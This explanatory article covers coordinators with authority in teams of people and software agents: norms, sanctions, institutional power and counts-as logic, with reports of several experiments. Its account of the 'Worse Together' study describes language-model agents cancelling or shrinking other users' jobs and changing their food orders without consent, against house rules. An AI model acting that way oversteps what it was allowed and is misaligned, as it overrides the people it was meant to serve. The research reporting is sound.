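# The authority of coordinators in teams of people and software, and its limits

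## What is a coordinator with authority in a mixed team?

A mixed team is a group of people and software agents working towards a shared goal. Some mixed teams have a coordinator, a participant with authority to assign duties to the others and, in some systems, to penalise those who neglect their duties. The coordinator may be a person, such as a dispatcher who sends out both ambulance crews and survey drones. It may also be a program, such as one that assigns a warehouse worker the next order, provided the worker has to take it. The team's members are the people and software agents the coordinator may direct. The principal is the person or organisation that appoints the coordinator and for whom the coordinator acts.

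"Software agent" has no settled meaning in computer science. *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives* (Dybalova, 2017), a doctoral thesis on rules for mixed teams, quotes a 1995 definition by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. They define an agent, roughly, as a computer system that can act on its own in some environment to meet the objectives it has been given. A spreadsheet is not an agent by this definition, but a delivery vehicle that plans its own route is, and so is a program that reads a team's mail and sends the replies.

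Dybalova calls the wider arrangement a human-agent collective, a term she takes from Jennings and colleagues (2014). It covers any collaboration that people and software agents enter to meet both their own goals and the group's. In contrast to older work on computer assistance, no member leads permanently. Drones may photograph a district unaided and then hand a tight manoeuvre to a human pilot; at other times the software plans and people carry out the plan. Wu and Or (2025), in *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, discuss a scheme that classes collaborations as led by people, led by AI or under shared control. They object that the scheme is static, while a real system can move from one mode to another as tasks and expertise develop. "Coordinator" is therefore best understood as a position that a person and a program can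 hold at different times.

### Autonomy

A coordinator's orders reduce what is usually called a member's autonomy. Researchers disagree about what autonomy is, and Dybalova collects several of their views. Castelfranchi and Falcone treat it as a relation that specifies who is autonomous, in which activity, and from whom. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. D'Inverno and Luck set a stricter requirement, that an autonomous agent generate its own goals.

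Dybalova uses a plainer definition, "freedom to select a course of action". This is the useful definition for teams with a coordinator, because it allows a member to have no say over the goal but a wide choice of means. For example, a driver ordered to bring insulin to a shelter before noon may still choose the route.

A team member's freedom can vary a good deal. Barber and colleagues, whose experiments Dybalova also describes, used three settings. A command-driven agent makes no decisions and obeys a master. Agents in consensus share each decision equally. A locally autonomous agent decides alone and may give orders to others. Under flexible autonomy, a member's freedom widens or narrows with the situation. Bradshaw and colleagues name three ways to change it, which are to allow or disallow actions, assign or withhold tasks, and change the resources available to the agent.

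### Norms and sanctions

Allowing, disallowing and assigning are all things that a rule can do. A norm is an explicit rule that obliges, forbids or permits something for a stated member or group under stated conditions. Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013), in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, confine themselves to norms that some authority issues, such as a government, an employer or a library, which leaves out habits and manners. They also point out that any one of the three notions yields the other two. Write O for "obligatory", F for "forbidden", P for "permitted" and ¬ for "not". Then, for any action α,

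Oα ⇔ F¬α ⇔ ¬P¬α

An obligation to report a blocked road is the same as a prohibition on failing to report it, or having no permission to keep quiet about it.

Software cannot apply a rule as vague as "help where you can". Drawing on Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, Dybalova says a norm must specify four things before a program can work with it: whom it addresses, which action or state of affairs it governs, what triggers it, and what ends it. For example, "Once the river passes two metres, every driver on the east bank must return to the depot within 15 minutes" specifies all four.

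Most norms govern actions, although people usually make them for the sake of results. Derakhshan and colleagues use the example of a lawn. Everyone knows how to comply with a ban on walking on the grass, but a requirement that the grass stay in good condition might oblige passers-by to restrain one another, pull up weeds and bring fertiliser. A team's goal tends to be a result, like the healthy lawn, so a good part of a coordinator's work is finding actions that particular members can perform and know that they have performed. Norms can also attach to a post rather than a person. A club's secretary has to send round the agenda, whoever holds the post that year, and a coordinator's authority likewise belongs to the position.

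A sanction is a consequence that the rules attach in advance to breaking a norm, such as lost points, lost pay or removal from a task. Some sanctions are meant to deter, such as a fine for tax evasion, which should be heavy enough to cancel whatever the evader gained. Others are meant to compensate for harm. Derakhshan and colleagues give the example of a library fine, where the library may even benefit from a late return if nobody else wants the book. A member may reasonably choose to break a norm and accept a compensatory sanction, but should not treat a deterrent that way. Members are likely to be confused if a coordinator doesn't make clear which kind it has imposed.

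All of this assumes that members can break norms. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, call norms soft constraints because agents can break them. Software breaks them too. In *Worse Together* (2026), language-model agents kept changing other users' food orders against written house rules. Boella and colleagues define a normative multi-agent system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and rules specify how, and how far, the agents may modify them. A coordinator with authority depends on these rules, because it is a participant whom they allow to set norms for others.

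### Suggesting, binding and penalising

Programs that direct people vary widely in how much authority they hold, and it is hard to judge how much from the wording of their messages. "Please take the parcel at bay 4" might be advice or an order. To tell which, one has to look at what changes when the message arrives and what happens if the worker ignores it.

If the program can only suggest, the worker still has no duty to take the parcel after receiving the message. Leaving it there may be foolish, but it doesn't break any norm.

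Institutional power is the capacity that a system's rules give a participant to create or change other members' duties by a recognised act, such as issuing an order. A program's message to a worker creates a duty only if the program has this power. A worker who ignores such a message is in breach, even if nobody ever does anything about it.

A program that can also penalise workers can dock their points, cut their pay or take them off the task when a breach occurs.

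Binding and penalising often go together, but they don't have to. Boella and colleagues mention legislators and police officers as separate roles in a normative system, and a coordinator could well be only a legislator, with someone else in charge of penalties. Penalties can also be automatic. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, presents a programming language in which a sanction follows once the system registers a violation, much as a traffic camera produces a ticket. A coordinator in such a system could issue orders backed by penalties without ever deciding to punish anyone.

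In *Algorithms at Work*, a review of research on how employers use algorithms to control work, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) identify six mechanisms. Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. Recommending corresponds to suggesting, and replacing to a penalty. Evaluation has no counterpart in the scheme of suggesting, binding and penalising, and it makes that scheme harder to apply. For example, one program might recommend the parcel at bay 4, record whether the worker took it, and pass the record to another program that assigns next week's shifts. The worker is formally free to refuse, but anyone who needs the shifts will treat the recommendation as an order. It therefore seems right to count the whole arrangement as having power to penalise, whichever component imposes the penalty.

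### Regimentation and enforcement

A designer who wants members to respect a norm can use regimentation or enforcement. Regimentation means building the system so that nobody can perform the forbidden act, or so that the act has no effect. Enforcement leaves the act possible, and relies on detecting and penalising it afterwards. Dastani and colleagues illustrate both with a railway station, where ticket gates that keep people without tickets off the platform are regimentation, and a fine for a passenger caught travelling without a ticket is enforcement.

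One system can punish some violations and prevent others. In the sample program that Dastani and colleagues give, the system lets a passenger walk onto the platform without a ticket but fines them 10 euros. It blocks any action that would put someone without a ticket on the train.

Enforcement works only on what the system can observe, so an undetected fare-dodger goes unpunished. Regimentation suits prohibitions much better than obligations, since a gate can keep a person off a train but cannot make anyone travel. Derakhshan and colleagues note that a designer can easily disable a forbidden action, but that an agent with only one action left may still do nothing. Because coordinators mostly want members to do things, they have to rely on sanctions or members' willingness for most of what they want.

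A prohibition may also be better left breakable, even where a gate could enforce it, because norms conflict and designers do not foresee every situation. Derakhshan and colleagues observe that British drivers must keep to the left, but that it would be absurd to wait behind a landslip when one could pass it carefully on the right. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the argument to software that monitors people. They see a temptation to turn every norm into a barrier once an activity moves onto a computer, because people are easier to constrain in a digital environment than in a physical one. They hold that this can infringe people's basic rights and make society less safe. It would also remove a source of information, because deliberate disobedience is sometimes a sign that the rule is bad.

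Slavkovik and colleagues make a conceptual argument, which they chose not to test on a toy system, and they do not say where a designer should draw the line. One proposal in Dybalova's survey is to regiment the norms that the application's integrity depends on, and to enforce those that the system cannot verify well enough to regiment or that members may sometimes have good reason to break. This is sensible, but somebody still has to judge which norms to regiment and which to enforce.

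### Where such teams work

Disaster response has been one of the main test cases for research on human-agent collectives. After an earthquake or a hurricane, responders must work out what is happening from their own resources and from local people, then deploy teams flexibly as conditions change. *A disaster response system based on human-agent collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016) describes software for this purpose. Researchers have often studied such teams in games because, as Dybalova points out, nobody can stage a realistic disaster for an experiment.

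Software directs people every day in warehouses and on driving and courier platforms. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines algorithmic management as the use of software, with or without AI, to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers have traditionally done. In the OECD's survey of employers, 90% of firms in the United States had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. That figure does not measure how many workers have a coordinator in the sense used here, because a firm counts even if its software only keeps records, and "instruct" may cover advice as well as orders.

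The newest setting is the office in which an agent built on a language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, assigns tasks to colleagues. According to the Hindustan Times' *US tech CEO uses AI agents to manage emails, track competitors*, one agent at the software company Asana monitors the engineers' capacity and recommends tasks for employees who are free. On that description, it only makes suggestions. Some employers give agents the appearance of more authority. The National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace* discusses agents with human names, job titles and places on the organisational chart, perhaps above some of the employees. The article puts responsibility on the employee who deployed the agent, wherever the agent sits on the chart. A high place on the chart also does not show that an agent can give binding instructions, which depends on whether the employees below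 it may refuse them.

### A flood-relief shift

In a hypothetical town after a flood, a dispatcher (the principal) appoints a software coordinator, C, for a six-hour relief shift. C directs four members. Ana and Ben are people, and each needs 20 minutes per delivery. D1 and D2 are software-driven vehicles, and each needs 30 minutes. The team must make 54 deliveries during the shift, or it loses 600 bonus points.

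## What does a team gain when one member can give orders?

Members of a team can settle many things by talking. If Ana is about to drive to the school shelter and D1 is already on its way there with the same supplies, one message is enough to prevent a duplicate trip. Agreement is harder when each has a good reason to be the one who goes. Discussion can bring out the reasons, but nothing guarantees that it will end, and in the meantime both may drive to the school, or neither. A coordinator can end the discussion with an order. The coordinator's choice may be no better than the one they would have reached themselves, but everyone then acts on the same plan.

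Scarce resources are even harder to share by discussion. Suppose the depot has one refrigerated box and every member needs it to carry medicine. Somebody must wait, but no member has the right to make another wait. Whoever asks first may get the box, or the members may share it so evenly that nobody completes a round in time. A coordinator can give Ben the box for the whole afternoon and make the others wait.

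Orders also save messages. If each of n members has to consult every other, n(n − 1)/2 pairs must keep in touch, whereas a coordinator needs only n links, one to each member. The four members of the relief team would need six links without a coordinator and four with one, while 50 members would need 1,225 without and 50 with. Consulting also takes time. C's team needs 54 deliveries in six hours to earn its bonus, and can make 60 if it works without a pause. If all four members stop for half an hour to agree on a plan, Ana and Ben can each complete 16 deliveries in the remaining five and a half hours and the two vehicles 11 each, which makes exactly 54, so the team loses the bonus if it talks any longer.

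A rule fixed in advance, such as "insulin before blankets", could do much of this without a coordinator. It settles who gets the box and requires no messages during the shift. But somebody has to anticipate the right cases and write the rule beforehand. A coordinator should therefore be most useful where the team cannot know its priorities until the work is under way.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

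The most direct recent test is *Worse Together*, the study in which agents changed other users' food orders. It ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, each with several users drawing on one resource that could not satisfy them all. In the main arrangement, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The researchers compared this with a single agent acting for all the users and with silent teams, whose agents could not send messages.

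The researchers call the single agent a "coordinator", but it has no other agents to direct. Comparing it with a team therefore measures what users lose when several agents split the decisions. The researchers separately tested what a team gains when one member can give orders to the rest. They report no human participants, and scripts and language models supplied the users' messages.

In the shared-budget setting, 4 to 16 researchers want computing jobs run overnight on a single budget of tokens, the units in which providers meter language models. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. The score is the total value of the finished jobs divided by the highest total value that could have fit within the budget. Agents never see these values, so they have to infer priorities from what users write about deadlines and consequences.

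In the merge-queue setting, four programmers each have a change to a program that they want tested and accepted before a release, but the one or two test machines cannot test all four changes in time. The score is again the value of the accepted changes relative to the best feasible plan.

In the clinic setting, urgent patients call a clinic that has no free appointments. An agent succeeds only if the urgent patient gets a slot by the deadline and the routine patient who lost that slot gets a new one.

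The last setting is a group order, such as a shared meal with a spending limit. One user makes a request, and the score is how often the final order respects it. For example, Darius has coeliac disease and asks his colleagues not to spend the budget on the special gluten-free dishes, because two side dishes will do for him. An order that respects his request comes to $91.90, within the $92 limit.

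The scores for two language models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were as follows, in per cent:

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent each | Opus 5, one for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merge queue | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |
| Group order | 44 | 88 | 37 | 75 |

For the group orders, the researchers also tried giving every agent written house rules, such as not removing other people's items without asking. The rules raised the share of requests kept from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, but both shares were still well below the single agent's.

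Part of the problem was that messages arrived late. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order, the request had been sent to the agent that placed it. But messages waited until the receiving agent finished its turn, and the request had arrived in time in only 47–67% of those runs. The researchers then reran failed runs, blocking an agent from ordering while it had unread messages. With the block, 73% of the Opus 5 reruns and 62% of the Sonnet 5 reruns kept the request, compared with 46% and 30% when nothing was changed. Letting only a lead agent place the final order brought no improvement, at 47% and 29%.

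In the shared-budget teams, the problem was instead that many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. By contrast, some agents built on other models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. One possible explanation is that somebody had to cut jobs and nobody was authorised to, so an unauthorised cut was better for the total than none, though perhaps not for the owners of the cancelled jobs.

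The clinic results give some support to the point about messages. Silent teams did at least as well as talking teams for four of the five models, and for Opus 5 the silent team led 81% to 70%. But the silent agents could still read one another's notes in the patients' records, so this result is evidence for shared records at least as much as for a coordinator.

The comparison in the clinic also favors the single agent, because the researchers screened those scenarios so that a single Sonnet 5 agent could reach 80%. The screening is a sensible way to make sure that failures come from coordination and not from the difficulty of the task.

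### Adding a lead

The closer test of authority added a lead to teams that otherwise kept one agent per user. In the shared-budget setting, the lead had no jobs of its own. In one version, only the lead could change jobs. In the other, which the paper labels advisory, every agent kept its controls, but the users told their agents that the lead had the final say. This is more than advice as this report uses the term, because it gives the lead institutional power, although no technical barrier enforces it.

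Both versions beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams with 4 or 8 users did better than the single agent, but the largest teams did not.

Authority may not explain all of this gain, because the lead also had better instructions. Every lead's brief told it to put the budget where it would do the most good per token and to avoid equal shares. Neither the single agent, whose brief ended "Do your best for everyone", nor the leaderless agents had this guidance. In several of the Sonnet 5 versions, the researchers also had to discard more than half of the runs with four users because of provider errors.

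In the hardest merge-queue scenario, with one test machine, the researchers separately varied whether the team had a lead and whether the agents knew the release manager's order of priority. Some teams were also told to drop the last change on the list immediately.

| Merge queue, hardest scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No lead, no guidance | 65 | 55 |
| Lead, no guidance | 38 | 44 |
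| No lead, agents know the order | 97 | 67 |
| Lead, everyone knows the order | 45 | 67 |
| No lead, order known, last change dropped | 83 | 95 |
| Lead, order known, last change dropped | 95 | 96 |
| Single agent for everyone | 79 | 79 |

A lead without guidance made things worse for both models. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did nearly perfectly on their own but badly with a lead. The four versions with a known order had only four or five runs each, and in the two easier scenarios a lead sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a lead was clearly not necessary for a good result.

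The clinic results support the same conclusion. In teams with no lead, giving every agent standing instructions raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. The main instruction was not to put off an urgent patient with a waiting list or a later date. Both rates are higher than the single agent's, though the single agent did not receive those instructions.

These teams seem to have suffered mainly because nobody had decided what mattered most. A coordinator can make that decision, but so can a principal who writes it down beforehand. If the principal can do this, appointing a coordinator may add little.

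### Software as a manager

A coordinator that has to work out the priorities itself needs considerable skill. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes the "manager agent" as a research goal. The proposed agent must be able to break a vague goal into interdependent tasks, assign them to people and software, track progress and clear bottlenecks, revise the plan when circumstances change, and keep the person who set the goal informed.

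They model the problem as a partially observable stochastic game, written

⟨I, S, b⁰, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩

I is the set of agents, which contains the manager and all the workers, human and software. S is the set of possible states of the project, and b⁰ gives the probability of each starting state. Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, and Oᵢ is what it can observe. P gives the probability of each next state, and of what each agent then observes, given the current state and all the agents' actions. Rᵢ is agent i's reward.

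A state includes the tasks and their dependencies, the workers, their messages, the work produced so far, and the weights the goal-setter gives to cost, speed and quality. The manager may be unable to see those weights, and they can change during the work.

The model is a game because each agent has its own reward. If the relief team paid Ben per delivery, for example, he would prefer the shelters near the depot, even though the team needs someone to drive to the far ones. If all the agents have the same reward, the problem is purely cooperative. Otherwise, Masters and colleagues propose looking for a set of policies that is both a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent gains by changing its policy alone, and Pareto optimal, meaning no agent can do better without making another worse off. An order can move a team towards such a set of policies, but the result is not an equilibrium if Ben still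 earns more by ignoring the order. The manager in their simulator cannot penalise workers, so the simulator cannot be used to test what sanctions would add.

The simulator, MA-Gym, has 20 projects, such as launching an airline route or negotiating a contract, with software workers and simulated human ones. The researchers used GPT-5, a model from 2025, as the manager and ran each project five times with a limit of 100 actions. In one mode, GPT-5 reasoned step by step and managed throughout the project. In another, it assigned every task at the start and left the workers alone. As a baseline, the simulator picked each action at random and GPT-5 only filled in the details.

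The continuous manager scored 0.31 out of 1 for reaching the project's goals, compared with 0.50 for the manager that assigned everything at the start and 0.14 for the random one. A language model marked most of the deliverables against a checklist. The continuous manager kept to the project's constraints better than the one that assigned everything at the start, scoring 0.59 against 0.48. But it was slow, averaging 47 simulated hours per project, largely because tasks queued behind others that were waiting for a human worker. Assigning everything at once was quicker in 16 of the 20 projects.

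Masters and colleagues reasonably conclude that intervention by a manager can sometimes do harm. Their result is evidence against constant direction, but not much evidence against direction in general, because the manager that assigned every task at the start was also giving orders. Continuous management also seems worthwhile where compliance matters most, since its lead on constraints was wider in projects with many documents and audits, such as contract negotiation.

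Newer models may manage better. GPT-5 reached more goals than the older GPT-4.1 and broke tasks into parts over 14 times as often. But the two models followed constraints and communicated with the person who set the goal about equally well, so better planning alone may not improve either.

### People working to a robot's schedule

Unlike these two studies, an older pair of experiments had people taking orders. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, asked 24 participants to assemble a Lego model, each working with a robot and a human assistant. The team had to fetch and inspect each of eight kits of parts before building it, and finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. The robot could only fetch, and two workers could not use the same inspection station at once.

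Every participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order. In one, the participant decided who did every task. In another, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot divided up the rest. In the third, the robot assigned everything, using a scheduling program. The robot always decided the sequence of tasks.

Participants did not like the middle arrangement best, as the researchers had expected them to. The more authority participants had, the less smoothly the team worked (p < 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in 50), and the less keen they were to work with the robot again (p < 0.001). They took about five minutes to assign all the tasks, and the work itself took about fifteen, whereas the program could produce a near-optimal schedule in seconds. When working with a robot, people tended to give themselves more than their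 share of the work.

In the second experiment, a person with the same limited abilities took the robot's place. Participants valued the human colleague more overall, but authority over the schedule raised their opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the person. The experiment does not establish whether workers with jobs to lose would feel the same about a software superior.

The contest suited the program. Scheduling under deadlines is hard for people to do in their heads, and the participants had to do it on a blank sheet of paper. The experimenters had timed every worker beforehand, so the program had all the facts it needed. In the later tests by Masters and colleagues, the manager also had to work out what the tasks were and what the person in charge wanted, and GPT-5 did much worse. The Lego result is therefore better evidence about managing a warehouse with fixed tasks than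 about managing the response to a flood.

### What central direction costs

A team that relies on one member fails when that member fails. If C has an out-of-date map, it can send all four members down the wrong road, and if it crashes, nobody knows what to do after the current delivery. *Worse Together* reports a fault that shows how a team without a centre spreads this risk. Agents built on one model stopped responding in 118 of the 120 clinic runs with silent teams. In the half of those runs where patients' details came in over several calls, at least 63 of 1,045 urgent patients (6%) rang an agent that no longer answered, and none of them got a slot in time. In the other half, no call went unanswered. If a single agent had been handling every call, nobody who rang after it stopped responding would have got an answer.

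Local knowledge can also fail to reach the coordinator. Ben may have noticed that a footbridge is closed, or that the people at one shelter have already left. Gombolay and colleagues cite earlier work in which veteran operators sometimes used rules of thumb to quickly produce better plans than an optimising program did.

The experiments that favour direction mostly leave out the work of keeping a coordinator informed. The single clinic agent heard every call, so it had all the facts without anyone reporting them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models, it beat the team by 93% to 57% when patients' details were scattered over several calls, but only by 97% to 93% when each patient gave all the details in one call. For that model, then, most of the single agent's advantage came from having the facts in one place. A real coordinator gets the facts only if members send them, and those reports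 offset some of the messages that central direction was supposed to save.

Finally, members who expect orders may stop using their own judgment. Ana might drive into a flooded street because C's route went that way. Masters and colleagues raise the related worry that people lose skills they no longer practise, so they suggest leaving some tasks to people. None of these experiments measured either effect, and members can be passive even without a coordinator, as the idle agents in the shared-budget teams were.

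Some evidence suggests that a coordinator does not need especially deferential members. In one version of the shared-budget test, the researchers told agents to follow the lead's decision and reopen it only if they had new facts. Adding this and a rule about releasing unspent reserves to the instruction to rank by value changed the average score by less than one percentage point. On that evidence, a coordinator would lose little by letting Ana question a route when she can see the water.

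## What gives a coordinator the power to make rules for others?

Ana may question a route that C gives her, but she has a duty to drive it unless C withdraws the order. If D1 sent her the same words over the same channel, she would have no such duty. C's power comes from the team's rules, and ultimately from the people who made or accepted them, rather than from its messages.

### Sending an order, having permission, and creating a duty

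Being able to send an order, having permission to send it, and creating a duty by sending it are easy to confuse. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, describe them at separate levels, as physical capability, permission and institutional power, and add another level for sanctions. Any of the three can be missing while the other two are present, as the message "Go to Mill Street" shows:

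| Who sends it to Ana | Able to send? | Permission to send? | Power to create a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, in the normal course of the shift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C, after the dispatcher told it not to | Yes | No | Yes |
| C, while the network is down | No | Yes | Yes |

Ana acquires a duty to go to Mill Street if C sends the message in the normal course of the shift, but not if D1 sends it. D1 breaks no rule by sending it, however. Grossi and Jones, in *Constitutive Norms and Counts-as Conditionals*, quote the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin, who holds that an act failing to meet the conditions for such a power is null, but is not an offence and leads to no punishment. In many countries, for example, a will made without witnesses has no effect, but making one is not a crime.

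Artikis and colleagues call an act "valid" if the performer had the power to do it at the time. Anyone at an auction can raise a hand, but the price goes up only if that person has the power to bid. An invalid order may look just like a valid one, so Ana might drive to Mill Street on D1's order and only later discover that she didn't have to.

Suppose the dispatcher told C before the shift not to send anyone to Mill Street without asking first, and C sends Ana there anyway. Ana still has a duty to go, though C has done wrong. Artikis and colleagues point out that powers and permissions have no fixed relationship, and that it is sometimes useful to forbid an agent to do what it has the power to do. One reason to let C's order stand is that Ana cannot see the dispatcher's private instructions to C. If C's orders were void whenever they breached those instructions, she would have to check each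 order with the dispatcher before acting on it. The law of agency holds a company to some contracts that its manager signed against private instructions, for much the same reason.

The drawback is that Ana may have to carry out an order that nobody in charge wanted. The dispatcher could avoid this by removing C's power over Mill Street altogether, which would make sense if the street were dangerous.

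### "Counts as"

In 1969 the philosopher John Searle proposed a general form for the rules behind such powers, in which one thing counts as another in a certain context. Raising a hand counts as a bid at an auction, but not on a bus. In "A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power" (1996), Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned this idea into a logic. In the notation that Grossi and Jones use for it, a rule of the relief team, t, might read

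m ⇒ₜ d

Here m stands for "C sends Ana the message 'Go to Mill Street'" and d for "Ana has a duty to go to Mill Street". In words, in this team C's sending the message counts as Ana's having the duty.

The subscript limits the rule to one institution. If C sends the message to a driver from the next town's relief team, no duty arises unless that team has a similar rule. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this could matter, in which a patient registered with a clinic in one state wants a vaccination in another. Health centres in each state follow their own policies, so a program acting for the patient has to know whose rules give its requests any effect.

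To derive Ana's duty, the logic needs one more symbol. Dₜ means roughly "according to team t". The derivation then runs as follows:

1. m ⇒ₜ d. This is the rule that gives C its power.
2. m. C sends the message.
3. Dₜm. The team recognises that C sent the message, because the logic grants recognition to any fact that a counts-as rule makes significant.
4. Dₜ(m → d). Every counts-as rule is also a constraint within the team.
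5. Dₜd. According to the team, Ana has the duty. This follows from steps 3 and 4.

In the logic, recognition is automatic at step 3, but a real team needs a record, or Ana and the dispatcher may later disagree about whether C sent the order.

The derivation also covers the other cases. No rule like step 1 exists for D1, so nothing follows from its message. If the dispatcher has forbidden C to send the message, the ban is an extra premise, Fm. C breaches the ban by sending the message, but all five steps still hold, so Ana still has her duty.

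Counting as something is different from causing it. C's message causes Ana's phone to ring regardless of who has what powers, but it gives her a duty only because of a rule. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard represent the two relations separately in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*.

Influence over a coordinator is also different from power. Suppose Ben persuades C to send Ana to Mill Street. Ana has to go, but Ben still has no power to give her orders. Similarly, in Jones and Sergot's example, someone who persuades an official to perform a marriage does not gain the power to marry people. Partly for this reason, their logic has no general principle for adding conditions to the left of the arrow. If C's message counts as creating the duty, it does not follow that C's message together with Ben's persuasion counts as creating it. This matters in practice for a coordinator that takes requests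 in ordinary language, because a member who learns which phrases work on it could direct colleagues without any authority to do so.

So far, the rule names C. A more useful rule would name the post:

coordinator(x) ∧ orders(x, y, α) ⇒ₜ Oᵧα

When a coordinator orders a participant to do something, the participant counts as having an obligation to do it. Grossi and Jones draw on the legal philosopher Alf Ross to explain why terms such as "coordinator" are so common in systems of rules. Ross imagined a tribe in which anyone who eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû", and anyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification. He thought the word referred to nothing but greatly reduced the number of rules needed. The word "coordinator" does the same. If any of five participants might hold the post and the post carries eight powers, a list that connects each participant to each power has 40 entries. Rules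 that refer to the post reduce this to 13, with five on how each participant comes to hold it and eight on what the holder can do.

### Power, liability, immunity and disability

Ana holds a position that corresponds to C's power. In "Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning" (1917), the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld argued that one person always holds a legal position in relation to another, and he arranged these positions in four pairs.

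| One party has | The other party has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | A duty | The dispatcher can demand that Ana make a delivery she has been given; Ana must make it |
| A privilege | No claim | Ana may play the radio while she drives; C cannot demand that she turn it off |
| A power | A liability | C can give Ana a new delivery; Ana's duties change if C does |
| An immunity | A disability | Ana's duties do not change after the shift; C cannot change them |

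Claims and privileges concern what people must or may do. Powers and immunities concern who can alter those claims and privileges.

"Liability" here means only that someone else's act can change one's position, and it doesn't imply blame or debt. The change may be welcome. Because Ana is liable to C, C can also release her from a delivery.

An immunity is the absence of a liability, and a disability is the absence of a power. If C's power lasts only for the six-hour shift, Ana has an immunity once the shift ends, and a message that arrives ten minutes later creates no duty. If the rules instead left C's power in place but forbade C to send orders after hours, Ana would have to make the delivery, though she would have good grounds for complaint. Under either rule, people might say that C "can't" give orders after the shift.

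### How systems record powers

Many systems for organising software agents record authority through roles. In MOISE+, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier published in 2002, a designer lists the roles in a team and links them by acquaintance, communication or authority. An authority link implies the other two, since a coordinator has to know about its drivers and be able to contact them. The model also records which goals each role is obliged or permitted to take on. The JaCaMo framework uses a version of MOISE to handle organisation. Kampik and colleagues explain that JaCaMo lets programmers specify a team's organisation and working environment alongside its agents.

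An authority link from C's role to Ana's role shows that C is above her, but not which of C's messages count as orders. The designer has to specify those.

OperA, which Virginia Dignum presented in 2004, gives more detail about how roles depend on one another. In a hierarchy, one role can delegate an objective to another, while in a market the other role bids for it. An agent takes up a role by making a contract with the organisation, and the contract can include terms for that agent alone. For example, Ana's contract might exclude driving after dark, while Ben's does not.

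Artikis and colleagues write a team's rules as an executable specification. A computer can run it on a series of events to work out which powers, permissions and obligations each agent had at a particular moment, which a chart of roles does not show. Their example is the contract-net protocol, in which a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager awards a contract to one of them. The award creates duties only if the manager had the power to make it at that time. If the dispatcher dismissed C at 3:00 and Ana received an order that C sent at 3:02, this kind of specification could show that the order was invalid.

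Munindar Singh's "Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems" (2013) treats power as a separate type of norm, alongside commitments, authorisations, prohibitions and sanctions. Each norm has a subject, an object, an organisation in which it applies, a condition and a consequence. An authorisation might let Ben read the fuel log, while a power would let him change what other members have to do.

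*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar format in its proposal for teams of programmers and software agents, but its types are obligations, prohibitions, permissions and commitments, with no separate type for power. In one example, an agent that leads the team has permission to create code branches, which are separate working copies of a program. Permission is enough for this because a new branch need not give anyone a duty. But if the lead only has permission to assign a task, it remains unclear whether the agent that receives the task has to do it.

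Dam and colleagues rely mainly on commitments, which members make for themselves. They write a commitment as C(x, y, r, u), meaning that x commits to y to bring about u if r holds. For example, a testing agent might commit to a coding agent to provide test results whenever the coding agent submits a change. If the testing agent fails, the job can go to another agent or a human reviewer under a further commitment. This could work well as long as someone is willing to do each job. Otherwise, the team needs a member with the power to assign it. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual agents but have yet to run their experiments with whole teams and human users.

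### Appointment, delegation and revocation

C has its power because the dispatcher appointed it, and the dispatcher must have had the power to appoint it. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) states the general principle that a power always comes from another power. The dispatcher may have received that power from a relief agency, and the agency from the town council. The chain must end somewhere, perhaps in a law, or in a rule that everyone accepts without asking who had the power to make it.

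A coordinator can also get its power by election from the members it directs. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues mention systems whose participants elect a governor. The governor either enforces rules that the participants make together or makes and enforces rules on its own initiative. An elected coordinator may hold the same powers as an appointed one.

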